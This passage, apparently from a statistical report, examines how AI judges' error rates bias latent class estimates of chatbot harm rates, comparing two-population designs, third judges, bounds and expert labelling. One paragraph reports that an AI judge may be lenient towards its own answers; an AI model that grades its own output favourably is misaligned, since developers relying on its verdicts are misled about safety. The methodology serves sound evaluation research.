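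Changing only the proportion of harmful answers does not change the judges' expected sensitivity or specificity. If the developer deleted half of the harmful answers at random, the judges' sensitivity on the rest would be the same on average. But safety training doesn't remove harmful answers at random, so sensitivity may change. Some papers on AI judges nevertheless treat constant accuracy as the normal case. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which recommends the Youden index for comparing judges, argues that sensitivity and specificity remain stable across datasets with different class ratios. Lee and colleagues justify the same assumption by pointing out that evaluators normally use one judge and one prompting strategy throughout. They acknowledge that length and style may influence verdicts. But their simulation of a changed harm rate holds the judge's accuracy fixed, and their tests on real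 data take the calibration labels at random from the same comparisons they score, so neither shows that error rates stay the same from one population to another.

### How unequal accuracy changes the estimates

The next table shows the results of applying the closed-form solution to the developer's two models when one or both judges are less accurate on one model than on the other. The judges' errors are still unrelated within each class.

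| What differs between the models | Newer model's harm rate | Older model's harm rate | Estimated sensitivity of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true values) | 4.0% | 20.0% | 85%, 70% |
| Newer model's harms are subtler for both judges (sensitivities 65%, 50%) | 1.9% | 18.6% | 88%, 73% |
| Newer model's harms are subtler for judge A only (65%) | 2.9% | 19.0% | 89%, 70% |
| Older model's harms are subtler for both judges (65%, 50%) | 9.5% | 25.2% | 59%, 44% |
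| Newer model's harmless answers are harder to clear (specificities 92%, 95%) | 2.7% | 13.7% | 99%, 86% |
| Older model's harmless answers are harder to clear (92%, 95%) | 5.3% | 26.7% | 75%, 60% |

As with shared errors, the fit gives the developer no warning in any row.

In the second row, the newer model's 80 harmful answers produce only 26 double flags. They would have produced 48 if the judges were as sensitive to the newer model's harms as to the older model's. The fit assumes equal sensitivity, so the shortfall lowers its estimate to 39 harmful answers. The newer model then looks almost ten times safer than the older one, when it is five times safer. If the judges also find the same disguised answers hard, as in the example of open and disguised harm, their errors are related too, and the estimates become 2.1% for the newer model and 17.7% for the older one.

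Small differences in specificity matter as much as large ones in sensitivity, because most answers are harmless. If specificity is three points lower for judge A and two points lower for judge B on the newer model's answers, that model's estimated harm rate falls to 2.7%. The estimate falls despite the extra false alarms because they narrow the gap between the two models' flag rates, which leads the fit to overestimate the sensitivities.

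Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard found a similar pattern for medical tests in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, when they simulated a test with different sensitivities in the two populations. The estimated sensitivity was biased towards the value in the population with more disease, because that population supplied most of the data on sick individuals. In the developer's case, 400 of the 480 harmful answers come from the older model. When the sensitivities differ, their estimates end up near the older model's values and even slightly beyond them. The newer model's harm rate, which she needs for the release decision, therefore has the larger relative error.

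The design is also more fragile here than a correction based on a single judge with borrowed error rates. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact large-sample bias of that correction. Written for harm rates, it is

bias = [harm rate × (actual sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) + (1 − harm rate) × (borrowed specificity − actual specificity)] / borrowed J

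If the developer measured judge A's error rates on the older model and used them for the newer one, the bias would be 0.04 × (0.65 − 0.85) / 0.80, or −1 percentage point. Her estimate would be 3.0%, compared with 1.9% from the two-population design. That design relies on double flags, whose frequency among harmful answers depends on the product of the two judges' sensitivities. The product falls by 45% when judge A's sensitivity falls by 24% and judge B's by 29%.

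She can't estimate the difference in accuracy from her two tables, but she can assume a value for it and solve again. If she fixes the amount by which both sensitivities are lower on the newer model, there are still six unknowns for six proportions. For the tables that the standard design reads as 4% and 20%, the results are:

| Assumed drop in both sensitivities on the newer model | Newer model's harm rate | Older model's harm rate |
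|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 points | 4.8% | 20.6% |
| 10 points | 5.8% | 21.4% |
| 20 points | 9.7% | 23.9% |

A drop of between six and seven points is enough to put the newer model above 5%. To claim it is below that limit, she needs reason to believe that its harms are almost as easy to recognise as the older model's, even before she allows for sampling error.

### How much AI judges' accuracy varies

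Judges' accuracy can vary greatly with the length of what they read. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a benchmark in which experts and AI judges decide whether web-browsing agents completed their tasks. The three judges' sensitivity, the share of real successes they correctly identified, was 84%, 88% and 88% on the shortest third of the agents' records, but 18%, 36% and 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length is the cause, since long records may also come from harder tasks. Judging success also differs from judging harm. Still, a difference a tenth as large would matter to the developer, and newer chatbots may well write longer or shorter answers than older ones.

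A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of task. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that chose the better of two responses. The judge passed the paper's overall test of usefulness on 485 items. But on the 154 items about following precise instructions, it picked the labelled answer only 58 times under the stricter of two prompts. A judge can therefore do well on average over a mixed set but poorly on one type of output, and a second population may contain much more of that type.

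Errors can concentrate on a few questions. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. It made 85 errors across 180 answers, 25 of them on five of the 130 points. With about 14 answers per point, roughly a third of its verdicts on those five were wrong, compared with 3–4% on the rest. A different mix of questions would have given the same judge a noticeably different error rate.

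Two other papers suggest that the variation is partly predictable. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained models to predict whether each of ten AI judges would agree with human experts on a given text, using features such as length, readability and topic. They then used these predictions to choose a panel for each text. These panels matched human scores better than fixed panels did on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, which would be unlikely if each judge were equally reliable on every text. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models the gap between AI and human ratings as a function of measurable features, which brought six AI judges closer to human ratings on two benchmarks. Neither paper is about harm, and both methods need human ratings to learn from.

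The accuracy of three AI toxicity judges differed between two parts of a single dataset. One part is the labelled panel in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, and the other is a training set of 28,194 responses. In the panel, 26.2% of the toxic responses and 4.3% of the non-toxic ones were flagged by all three judges. If the judges were as accurate on the training set as on the panel, the share of training responses flagged by all three would lie between those two figures, whatever the toxicity rate. The actual share was 44.4%. Chance can't explain a difference this large in samples of this size. Toxicity may be more blatant in the training set, or the researchers may have collected the two sets of verdicts differently.

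Adversarial prompts probably also change how accurate the judges are. Given the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a developer who compares answers to ordinary requests with answers to attacks should not assume that her judges are equally accurate on both.

A judge may also be lenient towards its own answers. Ameur and colleagues and Zhu both mention this self-preference as a known fault of AI judges, but neither measures it, and there is little evidence on how much it affects harm verdicts. If judge A were the newer chatbot and missed more of its own harmful answers, the result would resemble the third row of the table of biases, where only judge A's sensitivity falls and the estimate is 2.9%. The simplest precaution is to choose judges unrelated to either chatbot.

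Taking a majority vote over several runs of judge A doesn't solve the problem because, as Ameur and colleagues point out, it moves the judge's accuracy on each item further from one half. If judge A's verdicts on any given answer varied independently from run to run, a majority of three runs would raise its sensitivity to open harm from 95% to 99% but lower its sensitivity to disguised harm from 45% to 43%. The difference in its sensitivity between the two chatbots would grow from 20 points to almost 23.

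### Comparing designs

The developer's question determines one population, the newer model's answers to the requests she cares about, so she can choose only the other.

So far, she has given the same prompts to two models. Topics and requests are the same in both populations, so they can't by themselves make the judges more accurate on one than on the other. The models' answers can still differ in length, style and the kinds of harm that remain after training. An earlier version of the newer model may write more like it than an unrelated chatbot does, but its harm rate may also be closer to the newer model's, which could more than double the number of answers she needs. The extra answers are probably worth collecting if using the earlier version removes most of the difference in accuracy.

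**One model with two prompt mixes.** The newer model also answers a second set of requests that draw harmful answers more often. Its writing style stays roughly the same, and self-preference affects both populations to a similar degree. But the requests differ, and if the second set consists of attacks, the harmful answers may be disguised in ways that harmful answers to ordinary requests are not.

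She could try to avoid this by using the same risky requests in both populations and adding ordinary requests to one. Suppose 20% of the answers to the risky requests are harmful and none of the answers to the ordinary requests are. Adding four ordinary requests for each risky one then lowers that population's harm rate from 20% to 4%. The harmful answers in both populations come from the same requests to the same model, so each judge has the same sensitivity in both.

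The judges' specificities, however, differ between the two populations, because harmless answers to risky requests often discuss alarming topics. Suppose that judges A and B clear 95% and 97% of these answers, but 99% and 99.5% of harmless answers to ordinary requests. The design then estimates harm rates of 5.4% and 27%, when the true rates are 4% and 20%, because it applies the false-alarm rates from ordinary requests to risky ones and so counts some false alarms as harm. The developer could reduce this bias by adding harmless requests on the same alarming topics, such as questions about the history of chemical weapons, instead of ordinary ones.

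The developer could also sort the requests by type of harm and give each type the same weight in both populations. This balances the requests, but a judge's sensitivity depends on the mix of harm types among the harmful answers, which can still differ. Suppose half of the requests concern weapons and half concern scams, and the older model gives harmful answers to 20% of each. The newer model does so for 1% of the weapons requests and 7% of the scam requests, again 4% overall. If judge A catches 95% of harmful weapons answers and 75% of harmful scam answers, its sensitivity is 85% on the older model but 77.5% on the newer one.

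Fitting the latent class model separately to each category solves this problem. Judge A's sensitivity can then differ between weapons and scam answers, as long as it is the same for both models within each category. The developer averages the newer model's two estimates to get its overall rate. In large samples, fitting the categories separately loses little precision if the models' harm rates are far apart in every category. But each category needs enough answers for a stable fit, and disguised harm can still be more common in one model's answers within a category.

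Sorting by several features at once soon leaves too little data in each group. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' records into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and needed human labels to measure a judge's accuracy in each group. With 600 labels, only 21% of the records they wanted to score fell into groups with enough labels. With 4,800 labels, the share was still only 80%.

Removing the chatbot's name from the answers is easy and prevents a judge from reacting to it. A judge may still recognise its own style, and it will still find subtle harms hard to detect. Ameur and colleagues show that the bias can arise even when the judge cannot tell which agent it is grading, because different agents produce different material. In their partly simulated test with four agents, they corrected the scores using the judge's exact average error rates. The largest bias was still 24.5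 percentage points, and in 250 runs, ranking the agents by corrected score never put all four in the right order. The developer could ask another model to rewrite every answer in a uniform style, but the rewriting might remove harm or make it harder to detect.

Whichever design the developer chooses, the judge must work the same way on both populations. When Usami and colleagues replaced a neutral prompt with a strict one, the accuracy of a model based on Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82% to 59% on 102 items. The developer can easily keep the prompt fixed, but a provider may update the model between two batches of scoring. She should mix answers from both populations and score them in random order, so that any such change affects both equally. Crowd raters should see a random mix too, since they may become stricter or more careless as they work.

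She can also compare the two models' answers that both judges flag, nearly all of which are harmful in her example. If the newer model's flagged answers are longer or cover different topics, it is doubtful that the judges are equally accurate on both models. Similar answers are only weak evidence of equal accuracy, because the comparison leaves out disguised harms that the judges miss.

Running the same prompts through two closely related models and fitting each category separately seems the most defensible of these designs for her question. If no suitable second model exists, adding harmless requests on the same topics is a reasonable alternative.

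### Splits that cannot work

Randomly splitting the existing answers into two populations does not work, because both halves have the same expected harm rate. The split does keep the judges' accuracy constant, since each half contains the same mixture of answers on average. But the second table adds no information, so any estimate the formulas return comes from chance differences between the halves.

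Splitting the answers by one judge's verdict produces a large gap in harm rates but violates the assumption that each judge is equally accurate in both populations. Suppose the developer pools her 4,000 answers and puts the 584 that judge A flagged in one population and the 3,416 that it cleared in the other. Judge A flags everything in the first population, so its sensitivity there is 1 and its specificity is 0. It flags nothing in the second, so its sensitivity there is 0 and its specificity is 1.

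The formulas still return an answer. Judge A's flag rate rises from 0% to 100% between the populations, and both covariances are zero because its verdict never varies within either one. The formulas therefore give a harm rate of 0% among the answers that judge A cleared and 100% among those it flagged, which makes judge A appear perfect. They give judge B a sensitivity of 50%, when the true value is 70%. The developer has treated judge A as a gold standard, so her estimated harm rate for the pooled answers is judge A's flag rate of 14.6%, when the true rate is 12%.

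Less obvious versions of this split have the same fault to a lesser degree. If she splits on a second run of judge A, or on alarming words that judge A reacts to, the harmless answers in the high-harm group will be the ones that judge A tends to flag by mistake. A score from a separate classifier can work, but only if its errors are unrelated to those of both judges, the same condition a third judge would have to meet.

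### Applications so far

No published study appears to apply the two-population design to AI judges of harmful output. An appendix to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* describes a similar model for AI verdicts on several groups, where prevalence differs between groups but the error patterns are the same. It recommends the model only when errors are plausibly stable across groups, and does not apply it to data.

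The closest test of constant accuracy comes from Slote and Lee's *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, which studies ordinary classifiers. A check of the paper's published counts shows that accuracy is not constant on either data set.

In the breast cancer data, the two populations were groups of tumours with similar measurements, such as size and texture. The true share of malignant tumours was 63.5% in the first group and 12.2% in the second, but the design estimated 81.9% and 3.5%. One of the two classifiers, a random forest, labelled only 10 of the second group's 180 tumours malignant, when about 22 were, so it detected at most 45% of the cancers there. Its overall sensitivity was 79%, so it must have detected about 85% or more in the first group. A cancer is harder to recognise when its measurements place it in a mostly benign group. A developer who grouped chatbot answers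 by their wording could expect the same problem.

For the income data, the two populations were women and men. If the classifiers had been equally accurate for both sexes, the logistic regression would have labelled about 10% of the women as high earners, and the random forest about 14%. The actual figures were 5.8% and 7.4%. The design estimated false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.0%, when the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%, and miss rates of 39% and 21%, when the true rates were 55% and 48%. Shared errors may also have contributed to these underestimates.

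The estimated shares of high earners were much better, at 8.4% of women and 31.6% of men, compared with true values of 11.0% and 30.5%. Slote and Lee consider their results promising for order-of-magnitude estimates. That is fair for the income shares, but a developer could not rely on such estimates to distinguish a harm rate of 4% from one of 6%.

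## What a third judge, more populations or some expert labels add

The two-population design uses all six free proportions in the developer's tables, which leaves none to test its assumptions. She can get spare data by adding a judge or a population, or she can pay experts to label some of the answers.

With R judges there are 2^R possible patterns of verdicts on an answer, so each population gives 2^R − 1 free proportions, and S populations give (2^R − 1) × S. If each judge's error rates are the same in every population, the unknowns are 2R error rates and S harm rates, or 2R + S in all.

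| Judges | Populations | Free proportions | Unknowns | Left over for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

Only the designs with proportions left over can be tested. The developer fits the model, calculates the count it predicts for each cell, and compares these counts with the observed ones:

G = 2 × sum over all cells of (observed count × log(observed count / predicted count))

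If the model is right and the samples are large, G exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of samples when two proportions are left over. With six left over, the 5% threshold is 12.59.

Three judges on a single population provide just enough data to estimate the latent class model, with no degrees of freedom left to test it. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. By the model's estimates, prevalence is 5.4% and readers 1, 2 and 3 missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Reader 2 appears to be the least accurate. But Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3, whose agreement would then make both look better than they are. Because the model fits the data exactly, a test of fit can't distinguish between these explanations.

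### What a third population can test

In the geometric picture, each population's table is a point, and constant accuracy puts all the points on one line. Any two points lie on a line but a third may not, so adding a third population tests constant accuracy. The two proportions left over correspond to the two directions in which the third point can lie off the line.

The test is weak when harm is rare. Suppose the developer adds 2,000 answers from an earlier version of her chatbot with a harm rate of 12%. The judges are as accurate on it as on the older model, but their sensitivities on the newer model are only 65% and 50%, which leads the two-population design to estimate a harm rate of 1.9% instead of 4%. By a large-sample approximation, the test would reject the latent class model in about 7% of samples, hardly more than the 5% expected if the model's assumptions held. To detect the problem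 four times out of five, she would need about 70,000 answers from each of the three chatbot versions.

The newer model gives too few harmful answers for the difference to show. Its table has about 29 double flags, while a table with the same flag rate for judge A on the line through the other two models would have about 39. Chance could easily produce that gap.

Differences in specificity are easier to detect because they affect the 1,920 harmless answers. If the specificities were 92% and 95% on the newer model instead of 95% and 97%, the test would reject in a little over half of samples with 2,000 answers per model. With about 3,300 answers per model, it would reject in four out of five samples.

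A rejection doesn't show which population doesn't fit, because any two of the three points lie on a line. With a fourth population, the developer could check whether three of the four points lie on a line. Walter and Irwig add that a poor fit can have several causes, such as observers becoming more sensitive as they work.

Adding populations does not reveal every violation of constant accuracy. Suppose the developer makes all her populations by mixing the same risky and ordinary requests in different proportions. Every table is then a weighted average of the "all risky" and "all ordinary" tables, so all the points lie on one line, even if the judges raise more false alarms on risky requests. In the earlier example, the design estimated harm rates of 5.4% and 27% when the true rates were 4% and 20%. A third mixture with a true rate of 10% would fit perfectly, but its estimated rate would be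 13.5%.

### Why more populations cannot reveal shared errors

Shared errors move the "all harmless" and "all harmful" points off the surface of independence. But if the judges share errors to the same extent in every population, each population's table is still a weighted average of those two points. The tables therefore still lie on a line, and a model that assumes unrelated errors fits them perfectly.

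If the developer adds one covariance for harmless answers and one for harmful answers, she has two more unknowns than usable numbers, however many populations she adds. With three populations, she has nine unknowns and nine proportions to estimate them from, but each population's three proportions give a point on the same line in three dimensions. It takes four numbers to describe that line and one more for each population's position along it, so three populations supply only seven usable numbers. Ten populations supply 14 for 16 unknowns.

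Shared errors are occasionally strong enough to produce impossible estimates, but this is unlikely to help the developer detect them. Shared misses push judge A's estimated sensitivity above 100% only if the error correlation on harmful answers exceeds 0.61, and for these two judges that correlation can't exceed 0.64. Shared false alarms push judge B's estimated specificity above 100% only if the correlation on harmless answers exceeds 0.65. At a correlation of 0.5 on harmless answers, every estimate still looks possible, even though the newer model's estimated harm rate is far too high.

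### What a third judge can reveal

With a third judge, the developer can apply the two-population design to each of the three pairs of judges. If the assumptions hold, all three pairs should give the same harm rates, apart from sampling error.

Suppose that judges A and B have an error correlation of 0.5 on harmless answers, perhaps because the crowd raters consult an AI model. Judge C is a classifier built in a different way, and its errors are unrelated to those of A and B. In large samples, the estimates are:

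| Pair of judges | Newer model's harm rate | Older model's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.2% | 22.7% |
| A and C | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| B and C | 4.0% | 20.0% |

The disagreement shows that something is wrong, and the most natural explanation is that A and B share errors. But A and B could also have unrelated errors while C misses the same harmful answers as each of them. The developer has to use what she knows about how the judges work to choose between these explanations.

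Weak correlations are hard to detect this way. At a correlation of 0.5, A and B jointly flag about 36 more of the newer model's answers than they would if their errors were unrelated. At 0.1, the excess is only about seven, which could be due to chance, but it still raises the estimated harm rate from 4% to 4.7%.

The comparison also fails if judge C shares the others' errors. Suppose 2% of the harmless answers look so alarming that every judge flags them as often as it flags harmful ones. The latent class model then counts those answers as harmful and estimates harm rates of 5.9% and 21.6%. All three pairs of judges give these estimates, and the model fits perfectly. Adding more judges that react the same way would not change the estimates. A third AI model is therefore much less useful here than a different kind of judge.

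The developer could instead use judge C to let each judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between populations. Three judges and two populations then give 14 unknowns and 14 free proportions, so she can estimate the newer model's harm rate and the judges' accuracy on it from that model's answers alone. But with no spare proportions left, she could no longer test whether the judges' errors are unrelated.

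### Dependence models that fit equally well

When a test reveals shared errors, the developer can include them in the model, but she must decide what form they take. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that the wrong form can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few diagnostic tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right. They support this with simulations, real data and large-sample theory, so the problem is not limited to small samples.

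Two common ways to model related errors are the random-effects model and the finite mixture model. The first gives each output a hidden score for how misleading it is. The second supposes that some outputs are so clear that no judge gets them wrong, and that the judges err independently on the rest. Under both models, judges agree more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different models give substantially different estimates, and that these two are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. The review considers ten tests unrealistic in most medical studies. A developer could run ten AI judges cheaply, but she would still have to assume that one of the available models was approximately right.

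Even a single form can have more than one solution. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* gives an example with four repeated ratings by one judge, where two solutions produce exactly the same distribution of ratings. In one, the prevalence is 50%, the judge wrongly accepts 15% of negative items, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.5. In the other, the prevalence is 25%, the judge wrongly accepts 38% of negative items, and the correlation is 0.71.

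Outside knowledge is therefore more useful than a search for the best-fitting model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts ideally use what they know about how the tests work to decide in advance which tests depend on each other. This is difficult with AI judges because models with no documented connection can still make the same mistakes.

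### Bounds without independence

The developer could also make no assumptions about how the judges' errors are related and work out what range of harm rates is possible. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that with one population and no outside evidence, the range is 0% to 100%. This is because the judges' verdicts could follow the same distribution on harmful outputs as on harmless ones. The verdicts on all outputs would then follow that distribution whatever the harm rate, so every harm rate fits the data.

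Assuming that judges flag harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because equal rates satisfy that assumption. Assuming that they flag harmful outputs strictly more often barely helps, because the difference could be tiny. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also show that if a method always returns a confidence interval, and the interval contains the truth at least 95% of the time under such weak assumptions, the method must return the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

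To get a narrower range, the developer needs evidence about accuracy from labelled data. Suppose she knows that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b. The judge flags at least a share a of the harmful outputs, so the harm rate can't be more than flag rate / a. It also clears at least a share b of the harmless ones, which gives a lower limit:

(flag rate + b − 1) / b ≤ harm rate ≤ flag rate / a

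Each of these bounds uses only one judge, so it holds however the judges' errors are related. With several judges, the developer can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If that lower limit exceeds the upper one in a large sample, at least one of the accuracy figures must be wrong for her outputs.

On the toxicity panel, where experts found 65.0% of responses toxic, GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Taking its measured sensitivity of 0.795 and specificity of 0.871 as minimums puts the true rate between 49.7% and 70.7%. This range contains the experts' rate, while the earlier estimate of 51%, which assumed unrelated errors, was too low. GPT-4 Turbo gives a wider range of 39.1% to 73.0%, and Claude-2 gives 15.6% to 78.9%. Neither narrows the GPT-4 range, and nor does using the full pattern of all three judges' verdicts.

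The test was easy because the accuracy figures came from the same 1,000 responses. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer replaced them with lower confidence limits, the range widened to between 46.8% and 74.4%. The method also loses some information by treating the measured accuracies only as minimums. If they were exact, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a single figure, (0.562 + 0.871 − 1) / (0.795 + 0.871 − 1) = 65.0%. A developer should use the formula only if she trusts the measured error rates on her own outputs, and the bounds if she trusts only that the judge is at least as accurate as measured.

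The upper bound is of little use when harm is rare. Suppose earlier labels showed that judge A's sensitivity is at least 80%. Even if the newer model never gave a harmful answer, judge A would flag 5% of the model's answers by mistake, and the upper bound would be 5%/0.80, or 6.25%. The developer could never use this bound to show that the harm rate was below 5%.

### Bounds from several populations

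More populations can narrow the range without any labels, if the developer still assumes that each judge's accuracy is the same in every population. Economists call this assumption an *exclusion restriction*, because the population can affect the verdicts only through the true status. The appendix to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* suggests a linear approximation for calculating conservative bounds under this restriction.

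With two judges, the exact bounds follow from the geometry, since the ends of the line can lie anywhere outside the observed populations but inside the tetrahedron. A population with a very high or very low harm rate leaves less room for them. For the developer's judges, whose errors are in fact unrelated, the bounds with unlimited data would be:

| Populations, by true harm rate | Newer model (4%) | Older model (20%) |
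|---|---|---|
| 4% and 20% | 0% to 21% | 16% to 100% |
| 4%, 20% and 60% | 0% to 7.1% | 16% to 34% |
| 1%, 4%, 20% and 60% | 2.9% to 7.1% | 18% to 34% |

She doesn't need to know the new populations' harm rates to calculate these bounds. It is hard to find a population in which most answers are harmful and the judges are still just as accurate. Most answers to attacks may be harmful, but the judges' accuracy may be different on them.

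### Labelling answers within each verdict pattern

Expert labels can give the harm rate with neither assumption. The two judges' verdicts divide the newer model's answers into four patterns, and the developer knows how common each pattern is. If experts label a random sample from each one, she can estimate the share that is harmful within it. Then

harm rate = sum over patterns of (share of answers with the pattern × share of those that are harmful)

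This follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whatever the judges' error rates are and however their errors are related, but it requires the experts to be right. Walter and Irwig mention related two-stage designs from the 1970s, in which an error-free method checks a random subsample.

The next table divides 200 expert labels among the patterns so as to give the smallest standard error:

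| Verdicts on the newer model's answers | Share of answers | Share truly harmful | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2.5% | 94% | 15 |
| Only A flags | 5.7% | 18% | 56 |
| Only B flags | 3.2% | 13% | 27 |
| Neither flags | 88.6% | 0.2% | 102 |

A pattern needs more labels if it is common or if its answers are a mixture of harmful and harmless. The developer doesn't know the harmful shares in advance, but she can plan with the latent class model's estimates of them. If those are wrong, her estimate of the harm rate is less precise but still unbiased.

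The standard error of the newer model's harm rate is then 0.65 percentage points, including the chance variation in the 2,000 answers. The two-population design gives 0.77, and only if its assumptions hold. Labeling 200 answers drawn at random from all the answers, without using the judges, would give 1.4.

That comparison is somewhat too favourable, because a standard error doesn't describe the uncertainty about the last pattern well. About four times in five, the experts will find no harmful answers among the 102 that both judges cleared. This result is compatible with up to about 2.9% of answers in that pattern being harmful, which would add 2.6 points to the overall harm rate. To reduce this allowance to one point, the developer would need experts to label about 270 answers from the pattern and find none harmful. She can't save money by leaving the pattern out, because labelling only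 the answers that at least one judge flagged can establish a minimum harm rate but not a maximum.

### Using labels to test the assumptions

A few well-placed expert labels can also detect errors that would not show up in the judges' verdicts, however many populations were added. For example, if the false alarms of judges A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the latent class estimate is that more than 99% of the newer model's double flags are harmful, when only 55% are. Experts who labelled 20 double flags would find about 11 harmful answers instead of the expected 20.

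Harmful answers that both judges cleared take more labels to find, and the older model is the better place to look because it gives more harmful answers. If the judges' verdicts on harmful answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 3.3% of the older model's answers that both judges cleared are harmful, while the fitted latent class model implies 0.1%. Experts labeling 200 of these answers would find about seven harmful ones, while the fitted model predicts fewer than one. In 200 such answers from the newer model, they would find only about one.

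The developer can also include the labels in the latent class model. A labelled answer contributes the joint probability of its verdicts and its known status, while an unlabelled answer contributes the sum of that probability over both possible statuses. Albert and Dodd take this approach in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), which returns to the problem they had identified four years earlier. According to the NIH summary *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, they found that even a small percentage of gold-standard results makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. The labels show directly how often the judges are wrong together, so the model doesn't have to infer this from an assumption.

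### An experiment with 10% of items labelled

Zhang and Martinez tested a model of this kind on their repeated ratings by single AI judges. In each of 42 settings, they revealed the true status of 10% of the items and refitted the beta-binomial model. In the 35 settings where the judge's Youden index was above zero, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. In the other seven, where the unlabelled model can't work, the average error fell from 27.3 to 4.0.

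These figures overstate what a developer could achieve. The researchers sampled the truly positive and truly negative items separately, in proportion to their numbers, so the prevalence among the labelled items was close to the true prevalence by design, as they acknowledge. Each setting had at most 150 items, so labelling 10% meant about 15 labels or fewer. In a random sample of 15, the share of positives would have missed the true prevalence by about 10 percentage points on average. Much of the improvement may therefore come from how they chose the items to label. A developer can't copy this method because she would need to know the true status of every answer first.

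The labels also didn't help identify individual positive items. Across the 35 settings, the probability that the model ranked an unlabeled positive item above an unlabeled negative one fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when labels were added. The model with labels was fitted without the assumption that the judge beats chance, and with so few labels it sometimes swapped the positive and negative classes.

Their simulation with randomly drawn labels is a fairer test. It had 500 items, ten ratings of each, a true prevalence of 30% and 50 labelled items. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of each method, in percentage points:

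| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class model without labels | 8.3 | 31.8 |
| The 50 labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Latent class model with the labels | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the labels | 4.8 | 8.9 |

With a good judge, combining verdicts and labels was clearly better than using either alone. With a poor judge, the verdicts added almost nothing to the labels. The latent class model had an advantage in this test because the researchers generated the data from that model.

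### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a judge's flag rate without modelling its errors. The developer has experts label a random sample of answers and calculates

harm rate = flag rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (expert label − verdict) on the labelled ones

Labels and verdicts both count as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The second term measures the gap between the judge's flag rate and the true rate, and removes it. The method works for any judge, even one worse than chance, because the items to label are chosen at random. Zhang and Martinez recommend it, along with similar methods, when a developer has a properly drawn labelled sample and wants only an overall rate. The latent class model also estimates the judge's error rates and the probability that each item is positive.

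For rare harm, the result depends heavily on which verdict she uses as the prediction. With 200 labels among the newer model's 2,000 answers, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error of the 4% harm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random labels alone | 1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference with judge A's verdicts | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, predicting harm only when both judges flag | 1.0 |
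| Labels sampled within each verdict pattern | 0.65 |

Using judge A's verdicts makes the estimate worse than using the labels alone. The judge wrongly flags 96 answers in a set with only 80 harmful ones, so the correction varies more from sample to sample than the harm rate among the labelled answers does. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the verdicts less weight when they predict the labels poorly. Sampling by verdict pattern does better still because it assigns more of the labels to answers on which the judges disagree. Those answers make up 9% of the newer model's total but receive 83 of the 200 labels.

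## Whether the hidden class is the harm one meant to measure

A latent class model takes only the counts of flags and clears as input, and fitting it divides the outputs into the two classes that best explain when the judges agree. The model contains no definition of harm, and "harmful" is the developer's name for the class that the judges flag more often. That class may not match her policy, and she can't find out whether it does by collecting more verdicts from the same judges.

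### Two judges that react to wording

Suppose the developer's policy prohibits dangerous instructions, such as how to make a poison, and doesn't mention rude language. Both judges, however, react only to offensive wording. Judge A flags 85% of offensive answers and 5% of the rest. Judge B flags 70% and 3%. The 2,000 answers from each chatbot are:

| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and offensive | 20 | 100 |
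| Dangerous but polite | 100 | 60 |
| Offensive but not dangerous | 60 | 300 |
| Neither | 1,820 | 1,540 |

Dangerous instructions make up 6% of the newer model's output and 8% of the older one's, while offensive answers make up 4% and 20%. On average, the judges therefore produce the same tables as in the developer's original example, and the two-population design again estimates harm rates of 4% and 20%. She would conclude that the newer model is five times safer, although its rate of dangerous instructions is only a quarter lower.

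| | Estimated by the design | Dangerous instructions, newer model | Dangerous instructions, older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A | 85% | 18% | 55% |
| Specificity of A | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Sensitivity of B | 70% | 14% | 45% |
| Specificity of B | 97% | 95% | 86% |

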